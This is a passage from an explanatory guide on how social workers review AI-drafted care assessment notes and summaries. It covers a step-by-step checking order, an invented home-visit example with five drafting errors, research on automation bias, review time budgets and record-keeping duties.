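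To find omissions, the worker has to go through the source, because rereading the draft won't reveal them, and ask at each point whether knowing this could change the decision. The worker can start with the list from step 1, then move to the transcript, which may also include things the worker forgot. Social Care Wales counts this in the tools' favour, noting that a transcript may capture information that one person taking notes would miss. For an adult in England, it also helps to go through the ten outcomes in the eligibility rules and, for each one, look in the source for anything said about pain, time or danger.

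There is strong evidence that drafts leave things out, but the choice of what to look for rests more on reasoning. Forms tend to have boxes for needs and risks, so a person's strengths and wishes can be left out, even though the Care Act requires an assessment to cover what the adult wants to achieve. The transcript also won't include anything the worker saw unless somebody mentioned it.

In **step 5**, the worker checks every sentence that reports what somebody said, to confirm who said it, whether a "not" has been dropped or added, and whether qualifiers such as "sometimes" or "I think" have been kept. Medical researchers have recorded all of these errors, though nobody has counted them in care assessments. This step can come fifth because step 3, which covers statements about harm, should already have caught the worst cases, such as a missing "never" in "He's never hit the children". The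 remaining errors are usually less urgent, but they can still lead to somebody getting a service they don't want.

**Step 6** follows from professional standards more than from research. BASW says that social workers must be able to show how they reached a decision, and Sutton Council reminds its staff that Social Work England's standards require records to do the same. One test for an inference in the draft is whether the worker could explain it to the person face to face. If they could, they record it as their own judgement and give the reason; otherwise, they delete it. This step comes late because a worker who has just read through the source can judge inferences better.

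In **Step 7**, the worker checks who will do each action, by when, and whether anybody agreed to it aloud. Some evidence for this step comes from medicine, where notes recorded plans as done and options as decided. An action recorded under the wrong name is easy to miss afterwards, because each person assumes the other is dealing with it.

**Step 8** catches errors that no comparison with the transcript can, such as a word that both the worker and the software misheard. The evidence for it is indirect. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office checked 203 of these summaries and that 45 (22%) failed. Claimants have the best reason to notice a mistake, but they may correct only the interview record and never see the summary, which is what the official deciding the claim reads. The Home Office hasn't published its marking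 form, so it is unclear what counted as a failure or how many of the 45 a claimant would have spotted.

Few councils let people view their records online, so the worker usually has to send the text or read it aloud. Reading aloud often works better for someone with dementia or poor eyesight. Some texts aren't safe to send, because a letter about domestic abuse can reach the abuser. A parent also shouldn't edit a child's account. When a person disputes something the worker believes is true, the record should include both versions. Checking the draft with the person comes last so that they aren't left to proofread the software's work.

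### One visit with five errors

In this invented example, a social worker visits Mrs Doyle, who is 84, lives alone and has dizzy spells. Her son Martin is there too. The relevant part of the transcript follows, with the speakers' names worked into the text.

> The social worker asks about the dizzy spells. "Two this week," says Mrs Doyle. "One was on the stairs, so I sat down till it went." The social worker says, "I'll ring the surgery about those on Monday." Martin says he has power of attorney, "just for the money side". He comes every evening, makes her tea and leaves at eight. "I take her phone home with me," he adds, "because she was ringing my sister at all hours." The social worker asks whether Mrs Doyle would spend two weeks in a care home while Martin has his operation. "I'd have to think about it," she says. She stopped going to the day centre in June. "I don't miss that. I miss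 getting the bus on my own."

The tool produces this draft.

> Mrs Doyle has had two dizzy spells this week, one of them on the stairs, where she sat down until it passed. Her son Martin visits every evening to make her tea and holds power of attorney for her health and welfare. She has agreed to a two-week stay in a care home while he has an operation. She stopped attending the day centre in June and misses it. Martin will ring the surgery on Monday about the dizzy spells.

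It reads well, and nothing in it would look odd to a manager.

| In the draft | In the transcript | Step that catches it | What the error could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin holds power of attorney for health and welfare | "Just for the money side" | 2 (legal status) | If Mrs Doyle loses capacity, staff might let Martin decide where she lives |
| She has agreed to a care home stay | "I'd have to think about it" | 3 (consent) | The council books a place that she hasn't accepted |
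| Nothing about the phone | Martin takes it home at night | 4 (omission), or 1 if the worker wrote it down | Nobody asks how she would call for help |
| She misses the day centre | "I don't miss that" | 5 (negation) | The council pays for a day centre, and she still can't get the bus |
| Martin will ring the surgery | The social worker promised to | 7 (owner) | Nobody rings |

Citations would have helped with four of these, because each has a sentence in the summary to click on. The missing phone may be the most serious, but the summary has no sentence about it. Martin mentioned it in passing while explaining his evening routine, and summaries tend to leave out remarks like that.

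The worker's corrected text also includes things that weren't on the recording, such as the lack of another phone in the house and a call to Martin that evening.

> Mrs Doyle has had two dizzy spells this week. One came on the stairs, and she sat down until it passed. Her son Martin visits every evening, makes her tea and leaves at eight. He takes her phone home because, he says, she was ringing his sister at all hours. I saw no other phone in the house. Martin says that he has power of attorney for her money only. I have not seen the document. I asked Mrs Doyle about two weeks in a care home during his operation, and she wants to think about it. She stopped going to the day centre in June and doesn't miss it, but she misses getting the bus on her own. I think that with dizzy spells and no phone after eight, she could not call for help if she fell. I rang Martin this evening and he agreed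 to leave the phone with her from tonight. I will ask Mrs Doyle about it when he is not there. I will ring the surgery on Monday about the dizzy spells.

At step 6, the worker found nothing to remove from this draft but added their own judgement and the reason for it. Asking Mrs Doyle about the phone on her own matters because she may have said less with her son in the room. When the worker reads the text back to her at step 8, she might say that the dizziness began when she started a new tablet, which nobody had thought to ask about.

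The corrected text is more than twice as long as the draft, partly because of the new material and partly because it takes more words to say who said what.

### Checking a summary of someone else's file

Managers approving a care package have no memory of the visit to write down, and neither do duty workers, who cover urgent calls about people the team knows but they may not. For step 1, they instead list the questions their decision depends on: who lives in the home, what the person wants, whether anyone has alleged harm and what came of it, and who has legal authority to decide what. They do this before opening the summary so that its contents don't determine which questions they consider.

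Next, the social worker needs to know which documents the tool was given. The summary may cover only the part of the file that somebody uploaded, and the software may not have read handwritten pages, scans and photographs properly. Comparing the tool's list of documents with the file's index takes a few minutes and can reveal that a whole year is missing.

Then they should read some of the originals, choosing them deliberately. Suppose a summary leaves 20 documents uncited, and one of them withdraws an allegation that the summary repeats. A manager who opens four of the 20 at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the withdrawal. It makes more sense to open the latest assessment, the outcome of every safeguarding inquiry, anything from a court, and anything in the person's own words, whether or not the summary cites them.

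When a summary draws on a case file rather than a single conversation, the same statement of risk may appear in nine documents because eight people copied it. The social worker should trace it to the earliest document and check who said it and what they had seen. "Known to be aggressive" might rest on one evening in 2017. The social worker should then check later records in case somebody corrected it.

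If the summary and the documents don't settle a question, ringing the worker who made the visit is often quicker than reading more. A duty worker with only twenty minutes can't do all these checks, but should probably at least check the person's identity, current court orders, live risks to the person and to visiting staff, and whether anyone must not learn the person's address. The duty worker should then tell the manager which parts of the summary nobody has checked.

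Managers have a legal reason to make these checks. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026 people have had safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. They can get information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene, and contest the result. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome, so they usually wouldn't apply when a manager reads a bad summary and refuses a care package. The older Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case about schools, still applies. It requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. If a manager relied on a three-page summary when the withdrawn allegation was in the file, a court could ask whether the manager had taken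 reasonable steps.

### The Disclosure and Barring Service's summaries

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), whose work is closely tied to social care, already gives AI summaries to people who weren't present for what the summaries describe. It decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its annual report (Disclosure and Barring Service, 2026) records almost 110,000 people on its barred lists and mentions trials of a tool for summarising referrals. In October 2026 the DBS published an official transparency record for the tool.

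Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes that record at length. The tool reads the evidence in a referral and produces a PDF of key points, each cited to its source document. The summary is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens a case that arrived through the online portal, as over 80% of referrals do. Caseworkers use it at triage, the first look at a case. According to the record, they still review the evidence and make every decision themselves. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *Privacy Notice for DBS Barring Functions* (2025) also rules out automated decisions about people.

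A summary may have to cover many documents. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS online barring referral service guidance* allows 35 supporting files per referral. Its *DBS referrals guide referral and decision making process* says these should include minutes of disciplinary hearings, witness statements, and any council records of a safeguarding investigation.

Some of those council records may therefore also be AI drafts. Suppose a council's note says that a care worker admitted shouting at a resident, when it was the resident's son who reported the shouting. The DBS summary could repeat the admission and cite that sentence, so a caseworker who followed the citation would find nothing wrong. Only the council's worker could have caught the error, while the note was still a draft.

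The service's own controls compare the summary with the documents but don't use conversation transcripts. According to the record, one automated check tests whether each answer follows from the available evidence, and another tests whether it stays within the passages the tool retrieved. Illingworth objects that neither tests whether the tool retrieved the right passages. A summary could miss a whole page of the referral, or rely on a bad caption of a photograph, and still pass both checks.

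This objection holds for the automated checks. It is weaker against the human ones, because the record also requires a "mandatory review of source material", and a caseworker who reads the whole file will find the missing page. Illingworth sees the summary as a decision that a person needn't read the pages, while the DBS describes it as an addition to reading them. Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether caseworkers still read the pages once they have a summary, and there are no published figures on that.

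The caseworkers may well have time to read. According to the record, roughly 16 of them handle about 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. If they only do triage, they have around two hours per case, which is enough for many referrals, though perhaps not for one with 35 files.

The testing is harder to defend. After trials on made-up data, the service tested the tool on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each and then on about 140 real ones. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. Even a perfect result would have left a good deal of doubt, because a tool that left out something serious in 2% of cases would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of handling 140 cases without such an omission. At 1,200 cases a month, a 2% rate would mean serious omissions for about 24 people each month.

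False statements in a summary are also more likely to come to light than omissions. Before the service bars someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond. They can also seek permission to appeal. The person will therefore see any false statement the service relies on, and will have a strong reason to contest it. If the summary omits the worst evidence and the case closes at triage, the person referred has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may never have heard of the referral.

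The service's main quality figure is a rate of 99.94% for barring cases closed over the last three years. This isn't enough to answer the question, because a case counts against the rate only if somebody later judges the outcome incorrect. The figure also stops at March 2026, and the service was still developing the tool in the year before that.

Caseworkers could adapt the steps without changing the software. They could read the dismissal letter and the main witness statement first, note what the person is accused of doing and to whom, and only then open the summary. They could then read the documents it doesn't cite. This is a little awkward because the tool shows the summary as soon as they open the case.

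### When to start again

Some drafts aren't worth correcting. If a draft contains another person's information, the worker should stop, report a possible data breach and write the text again from scratch. If the recording failed during an important part of the conversation, the worker should write that part from notes and memory, and say so in the record. If the tool has deleted the audio and transcript and the worker took no notes, the worker can keep only what they clearly remember, which amounts to rewriting the draft.

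Errors tend to cluster, so two unsupported statements about risk, harm, capacity or consent in one draft are probably reason enough to start again. The threshold of two is a judgement, and no study supports choosing it over three.

A draft can also be accurate but put the emphasis in the wrong place, like the three paragraphs on Mr Lewis's knee. Correcting single sentences won't change that, so the worker would do better to write the analysis from the step 1 list and take only the facts from the draft. The worker should also write the conclusion of a capacity assessment themselves, because it has to be the assessor's own reasoning. If a child said anything about being hurt, the worker should play the recording, then copy the question and the answer word for word from the transcript, not the draft.

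If the tool produces another version, the new text needs checking from step 2 onwards. Comparing the two versions can help show where to look for errors, especially where they differ. Points on which they agree may still be wrong, because both versions may repeat the same misheard word.

A worker who rejects a summary can still use the transcript, which is often better than the summary. The worker should also report the rejected draft to whoever manages the tool in the council. A noisy kitchen may have caused a single bad draft, but if six colleagues have rejected drafts from the same template in a month, the template is probably at fault, and none of them could tell that from their own drafts alone.

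## Whether review works when time is short

A review is nominal if somebody just opened the text and approved it, and effective if they were likely to find any serious errors. The sign-off looks the same in both cases. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a worker who spends two minutes on a draft can read about 480 words. That may be enough for a note of a phone call, but not to read a three-page assessment once, let alone compare it with anything else.

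In *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI scribes, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that human review works only if the reviewer is good at it and the review actually happens. They found that published evidence on these tools addresses neither condition, because researchers have mostly measured how long notes take and how burdened staff feel.

Public support for the tools also depends on review. At the February CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers each read one of three accounts of a needs assessment. The social worker took notes by hand in one account, and a tool like Magic Notes wrote a summary in the other two, only one of which mentioned that a social worker checked it. Carers rated the process much worse on almost every measure when the account mentioned no check. They rated the checked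 version higher than handwritten notes on transparency but lower on privacy. The experiment suggests that people will trust a nominal review as readily as an effective one, since a mention of checking was enough to reassure the carers.

### Why people stop looking for errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a strict way to measure it by counting the cases where someone reaches the right answer alone, then abandons it after seeing a wrong one from the software. For example, a social worker might correctly remember that Mrs Hall's daughter had fallen, read in the draft that Mrs Hall had fallen, and decide that their own memory was wrong.

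Fluent writing may make this more likely. Handwritten notes have gaps and question marks where the writer was unsure, whereas an AI draft can present a guess as confidently as everything else. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this as a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. Raka and colleagues add that a polished note invites quick acceptance.

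Rare errors cause a different problem. If 0.5% of statements are wrong, about three in four 60-statement drafts contain no false statements. A worker who traces every sentence will usually find nothing false, and may sensibly start to check less. That saves time on the accurate drafts but misses the errors in the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a new user who sees a run of good drafts in the first week could get into the habit of checking too little.

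The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions occur in social work. The social workers Parker describes were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools, and Community Care reports that some people in the 2024 Magic Notes trial found editing slow because the software took a long time to process changes. Suppliers can fix slow editing more easily than councils can change how staff feel about the tools.

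*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse as inconclusive, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. A social worker in a hurry may therefore trust an AI-drafted summary no more than usual. But if they have no time to open the transcript, they will still miss any error that can be found only by checking it.

### Experiments with wrong AI output

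The clearest experiment on professionals comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

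| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The percentages probably don't carry over to care assessments, because a mammogram can be ambiguous, while a social worker who opens the transcript will often find the right answer stated plainly. The experiment is better evidence of how strongly a suggestion can influence an expert than of how many errors a reviewer would miss.

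Bad AI advice can also lead people to make worse decisions than they would with no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision in 62% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 50% when they saw the AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals with a similar result. In that study, correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, which helps explain why sensible people come to rely on AI advice.

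Knowing about AI's faults doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received accurate suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had planted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

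Other studies give more reason for hope. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence gave experts tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no reason to review the AI's advice properly. Social workers do have a reason, because they answer for the record and often know the person. But the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task, so expertise alone isn't enough to prevent the bias.

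In all these experiments, people made decisions with AI advice rather than correcting a page of text. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a hurried review in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They took 100 hospital admissions in New York, each with one summary by the patient's own doctors and one by a language model. Ten junior doctors studied each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each summary without being told who or what had written it. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing their origin.

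The edited AI summaries were more complete but kept more false statements. The senior doctors judged that the human-written version had less invented or erroneous content in 26% of comparisons, and that the AI version had less in 9.5%. They saw no difference in the rest, and most of the differences they saw were slight.

The AI drafts averaged 282 words, so reading one took over a minute of the three available and left less than two for checking and editing. A social worker with a three-page assessment would need more than ten minutes just to work at the same rate.

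Trust in machines is unlikely to explain the result, because the junior doctors didn't know which summaries came from the AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* quotes Small's warning that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct, but that probably didn't happen here. The AI drafts may have read more smoothly, or they may have contained more errors from the start. The study shows that trained doctors left errors in AI drafts after a three-minute edit. It can't show what share of the errors they caught, because the researchers hadn't planted the errors or counted them before editing.

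Nobody appears to have published a planted-error experiment with social workers. In the nearest study, *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe called Care Fish to four social workers in South Korea, who used it for two weeks in home care for older people. The workers found and corrected errors while re-entering the text into their existing systems. The abstract gives no count of the errors they missed, so the result shows only that this kind of review catches some errors.

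### What might help reviewers

The most popular aid is a link from each statement to its source. NYU Langone, the hospital group in Small and colleagues' study, later added such links and planned a randomised trial of the tool. The idea is sound, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A busy worker is more likely to check a statement if one click brings up the right passage.

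But links to sources help only if readers follow them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested summaries with source references on eight doctors, who answered 19 questions about each of eight heart patients. The doctors valued the references for checking. They were about as accurate with a summary (86.7%) as with the records alone (88.1%), and the small difference in time could easily have been due to chance. When they had a summary, they used only the summary to answer 69.5% of the questions. The references were at the bottom of the page, and one suggestion was to let readers hover over a reference to see the source instead of scrolling down. The researchers planted no errors in the summaries, so the study doesn't test whether references help people catch them.

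Citations could make a draft too persuasive. In Joung and colleagues' study, workers treated the recording and the AI's citations as a kind of authority, which they weighed against their own observations. If a citation shows Mrs Doyle saying she eats well, the worker may start to doubt what they saw in her fridge.

Another approach is to show where the software's output is uncertain. There seems to be little direct evidence on highlighting doubtful words in a draft, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested a related idea, in which the AI withheld its uncertain output. This raised clinicians' accuracy on the difficult cases from 50% to 55%, compared with 62% when they worked without AI. It also increased false negatives, where clinicians failed to act on a problem that was there. A care summary that leaves out a doubtful sentence without saying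 so could have the same effect, because the reader would assume there was nothing to report. A visible note such as "answer unclear, listen at 14:20" would at least show the worker where to check.

Making people think before they see the draft also seems promising, and is why the checking order starts with writing down the main points from memory. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) reports a test at Yale in which 47 first-year medical students wrote their own notes of a practice consultation, then received an AI note and could revise theirs. The revisions barely changed the notes' quality. The main exception was the section on the patient's chief complaint, where the share of fully acceptable entries fell from 45% to 34%. Only 17% of the AI notes said in that section how long the symptoms had lasted, so some students probably replaced a good entry with a shorter, worse one.

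This is weak evidence for writing first, because no group started from the AI note for comparison. The researchers think writing first may have protected the students from relying too heavily on the AI. But the fall in that section suggests that people can write down the right answer and still replace it with the AI's version.

Retyping may also force a check, since the Korean workers found errors while re-entering text. British social workers who paste a draft into the case system skip that step. Making them retype whole assessments would use up much of the time the tool saves, but retyping only the statements about risk and consent might be worth a trial.

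Software could also check the draft, but it seems weakest at finding omissions, where reviewers most need help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes how AI checkers miss omissions in clinical notes. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, about 25% of the inventions suspected by AI models survived an attempt to refute them, compared with 6% of the suspected omissions. Some of the rejected omissions were probably harmless, but a council shouldn't treat a clean result from an automated checker as proof that a draft is complete.

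Training could give reviewers practice with known errors. Raka and colleagues propose that trainees correct notes with planted mistakes, rate how confident they are that they caught everything, and then see how many they missed. This would suit social work well, because nobody in the Ada Lovelace interviews reported errors slipping through in their own work. A council could run the exercise in an afternoon with a recorded role play and five planted errors. Whoever writes the answer key should work from the transcript rather than a colleague's note, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that all 98 human-written reference notes it audited differed materially from their transcripts.

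### A time budget from Swindon

The Ada Lovelace Institute found no agreed standard for how long a review should take. According to Parker, some social workers spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that some scanned the draft for glaring errors for two minutes before pasting it into the council's system, while others went line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Training didn't establish a standard either. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), a digest of Community Care's coverage, highlights a lack of training and guidance and inconsistent safeguards.

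In Swindon, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, conversations fell from 90 minutes to 30 and write-ups took 150 minutes less. These figures provide a basis for roughly estimating how long an effective review would take. At 150 words a minute, a 30-minute conversation produces a 4,500-word transcript. The table shows the estimate if the worker reads the whole transcript at 240 words a minute, reads a 1,200-word draft, and traces 12 high-stakes statements at 45 seconds each.

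| Task | Minutes | Share of the 150 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | 19 | 13% |
| Reading the draft | 5 | 3% |
| Tracing 12 statements | 9 | 6% |
| Total | 33 | 22% |

So a fairly thorough review would use a little over a fifth of the time saved on writing, before any corrections or a call to the person. Tracing each statement might also take longer than 45 seconds. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that checking 28 medical claims against the research literature takes about 70 minutes, or two and a half minutes each. Finding a sentence in a transcript should be quicker, but even at two and a half minutes a statement, the whole review would take 54 minutes, just over a third of the time saved.

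The length of the conversation matters more. If it had stayed at 90 minutes, the transcript would have 13,500 words and take 56 minutes to read, and the review would use nearly half the time saved. Review looks feasible in Swindon partly because people said less, or had less time to speak.

The conversation length is slightly uncertain. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) gives 35 minutes, not 30. A conversation of that length contains 5,250 words and takes about 22 minutes to read, which hardly changes the time budget.

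The write-up figure is a bigger problem. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* says write-ups used to take "up to" four hours, which sounds like a maximum, while the council presents four hours as the usual time. If the average was three hours, the fall to one and a half saved 90 minutes. The council's headline result, a 63% cut in administrative time, almost exactly matches the fall from four hours to one and a half (62.5%), so the two may be the same measurement.

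Neither the council nor Beam mentions review. If the 90 minutes spent on a write-up already included a proper check, the 150 minutes saved are a net gain. If workers only skimmed the drafts, an effective review would bring the write-up to about two hours. The published accounts also don't explain how anyone measured the times, how many errors remained, or how many of the 184 recorded meetings were Care Act assessments. The 19 social workers and one support officer who took part each used the tool about nine times on average.

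If staff estimated their own times, the saving could be smaller than it looks. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports a small pilot in which doctors felt a summarising tool had cut their effort, but the time it saved was modest by comparison. In Verma and colleagues' study, seven of the eight doctors said the summaries would save them time, but the measured difference wasn't significant.

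Other councils may have much less time to spare. System C's *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount*, a supplier's account, gives write-up times of one to two hours before its tool and 30 to 60 minutes or less after it. A 33-minute review would use more than half, or all, of the roughly half an hour to an hour saved. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff, which found that AI-drafted replies could sometimes add editing work. A council shouldn't assume review will fit into the time saved until it has measured both in its own teams.

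### Who gets the saved time

Parker argues that councils should protect the saved time so that social workers can spend it on review, instead of counting it as an efficiency saving. Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study felt that they benefited from the saved time and could decide how to use it. One team leader thought this could change if managers introduced higher caseloads or quicker appointments. Stephen Morgan says the situation has already changed in some areas.

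Ministers want the time saved by AI drafting to go to people who need care. When the national guidance came out in November 2026, Alison McGovern, the care minister, spoke of shifting the focus back to caring, and Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, spoke of more time to listen to children and work with families. Neither minister mentioned time for checking drafts in their statement. The British Association of Social Workers asked in Community Care whether the tools would free time for relationships or "simply result in increased caseloads".

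In its headline, System C markets the time saved as a way to complete more assessments without more staff. A council with a long queue has good reason to want this, since people waiting for an assessment don't benefit from careful checks on someone else's draft. But if the council fills all the saved time with new cases, it leaves none for checking the additional drafts those cases produce.

In Worcestershire, the dispute is about jobs. Eichler reported in November that the council plans to cut about 100 posts, including 22 at risk in social care. Beam Notes could free 20% to 30% of social workers' time. Unison worries that automation will replace people, but Adam Kent, the deputy leader, expects AI to improve both productivity and accuracy.

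The disagreement depends partly on how many social workers use the tool. If it frees 20% of each person's time, 110 full-time social workers would need to use it to free as many hours as 22 full-time posts provide. At 30%, about 73 would. With fewer users, the service loses more hours than it gains, and only with more does it have time left over for review, visits and new cases. This assumes that staff must still do all the work of the lost posts, whereas Kent could reply that the AI will do some of it. The calculation also depends on whether the 20% to 30% saving already accounts for the time workers spend checking their drafts, which Eichler's report doesn't settle.

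Both sides could agree to subtract review time before counting any time as saved. On Swindon's figures, that would still leave nearly two hours per assessment to divide between longer visits, shorter queues and a smaller budget. A council that counts the full two and a half hours as saved in effect leaves no time to check the drafts properly, perhaps without meaning to.

### When there is no time to review

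When a social worker is short of time, the easiest remedy is to use the AI tool for less. Some people in the Ada Lovelace study used it only for transcription. A worker with ten minutes could write a short note from memory, check two or three points in the transcript, and not use the AI summary. The note will omit more than a full draft would, but the worker will know where every sentence came from. In a busy week, it also makes sense to decide before each visit whether the conversation needs an AI draft.

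If the draft already exists and is needed today, the worker should spend the first nine minutes on the statements about risk, harm, capacity, consent and eligibility. The worker may catch a serious omission by spending five more minutes comparing the draft with a list of main points written from memory. This is a partial review, so the worker shouldn't sign off the document as fully checked.

A worker who has checked only part of a draft can mark the rest as unreviewed, in words a stranger would understand: "AI draft from the visit on 3 December. I have checked the medication and the account of the fall against the transcript. I have not checked anything else." A general warning that AI can make mistakes is much less useful, because the next reader can't see from it which sentences have been checked. Even a precise label may get lost when somebody copies a paragraph into another document.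 Where council policy requires a full review before text enters the case record, as in Dumfries and Galloway, the draft has to stay out until someone has checked all of it.

If this keeps happening, the worker should tell their manager in writing and include the numbers. Six assessments at 33 minutes each need over three hours of review, and a worker with one free hour can't do them all properly. The manager can move a deadline, reassign a case, ask for shorter handwritten notes, or accept that some drafts will stay unreviewed for now. The message should also say when the tool deletes the recordings, because after that the worker will have less to check the drafts against.

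## How to record the review and who answers for the text

Once an assessment is in the case record, the only evidence of the review is what the worker wrote down about it. Someone may need that evidence a year later, when the worker has left and the recording is no longer available.

### The duties behind a signature

Social workers' professional duties apply to AI-drafted text, although they don't mention it. Social Work England's *Professional standards* commit social workers to keeping clear, accurate records and "documenting how I arrive at my decisions". A social worker can meet the duty of accuracy by correcting a draft, but hasn't explained their decision if the reasons recorded are the software's. Social Work England's *Professional standards guidance* applies the standards to every role and setting, so a manager who is a registered social worker has the same duties when approving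 a care package from a summary.

Social Work England, the regulator, can investigate a social worker whose records are inaccurate. In one case, a former employer complained in September 2024 that a social worker had falsified records, and the regulator's first listed concern was a failure to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date case records. Missing an error in a draft is much less serious than falsifying a record, but signing for a check that never took place arguably creates a false record too. That is a good reason to word a review entry carefully.

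Scotland has its own regulator, the Scottish Social Services Council. At the CELCIS webinar in February, Stephen Morgan said that the regulator's code requires accurate and transparent records. He said Dumfries and Galloway's rule making staff responsible for every note is consistent with that code.

Data protection law adds duties, mainly for the council. Under the UK GDPR, the council must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. People can have wrong information corrected and incomplete information completed, normally within a month of asking. An opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it, as long as the record shows that it is an opinion. An unattributed statement such as "Mrs Doyle is confused" is hard to defend as anyone's opinion, particularly if a language model wrote it.

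The law on automated decisions also requires more than a signature. If a significant decision relies on health data, as most care decisions do, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 stops a council leaving it to software alone except in narrow circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. Human involvement has to be meaningful to count. If a tool's drafts recommended refusing care and a manager approved forty of them in an afternoon, a court might doubt that the involvement was meaningful, even with the manager's name on every refusal.

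Some regulators abroad place the duty more directly on the individual. OCSWSSW's *Practice Notes* (2026), published in October by Ontario's social work regulator, hold social workers to the same standards whatever technology they use, and make identifying and addressing a tool's risks their "sole responsibility". The National Association of Social Workers in the United States, a professional body and not a regulator, takes a looser position. NASW's *AI Use is Rising Among Social Workers and Their Clients* (2026) describes a duty to comply with emerging ethical standards, which is hard to act on until those standards are settled.

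### What carers expect of a review

In the York experiment, reported in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) measured how much review affected carers' opinions. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. Depending on the version, the social worker typed notes on a laptop, checked and corrected an AI summary, or used the AI summary "without manually checking its accuracy against the recording".

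That wording is harsher than Meers's description at the webinar, in which the last version didn't mention a check. The carers were reacting to a worker they knew had skipped the check. The table gives their average ratings, on a scale with a midpoint of 3.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| let Alex express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
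| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| respected privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| collected only necessary information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| was impartial | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |

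Unreviewed AI notes scored significantly lower than both alternatives on every measure except the collection of information. Carers who agreed that the worker had enough information for a fair decision outnumbered those who disagreed by 43 percentage points when the worker had reviewed the AI notes. When the worker hadn't reviewed them, carers who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 14 points.

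Reviewed AI notes did about as well as typed notes on six measures, including transparency, where the lead for AI that Meers mentioned at the webinar was not statistically significant. The reviewed AI notes did worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only what was necessary. Better checking probably wouldn't close those gaps, because they seem to come from the recording itself.

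The participants came from an online panel and aren't representative of carers. About half cared for somebody who had received a needs assessment, but only 10% had received one themselves, and all of them were judging a story. In nearly 46,000 words of comments, many who broadly favoured the tools wanted the person assessed to be able to see and correct the summary.

### What a review entry should contain

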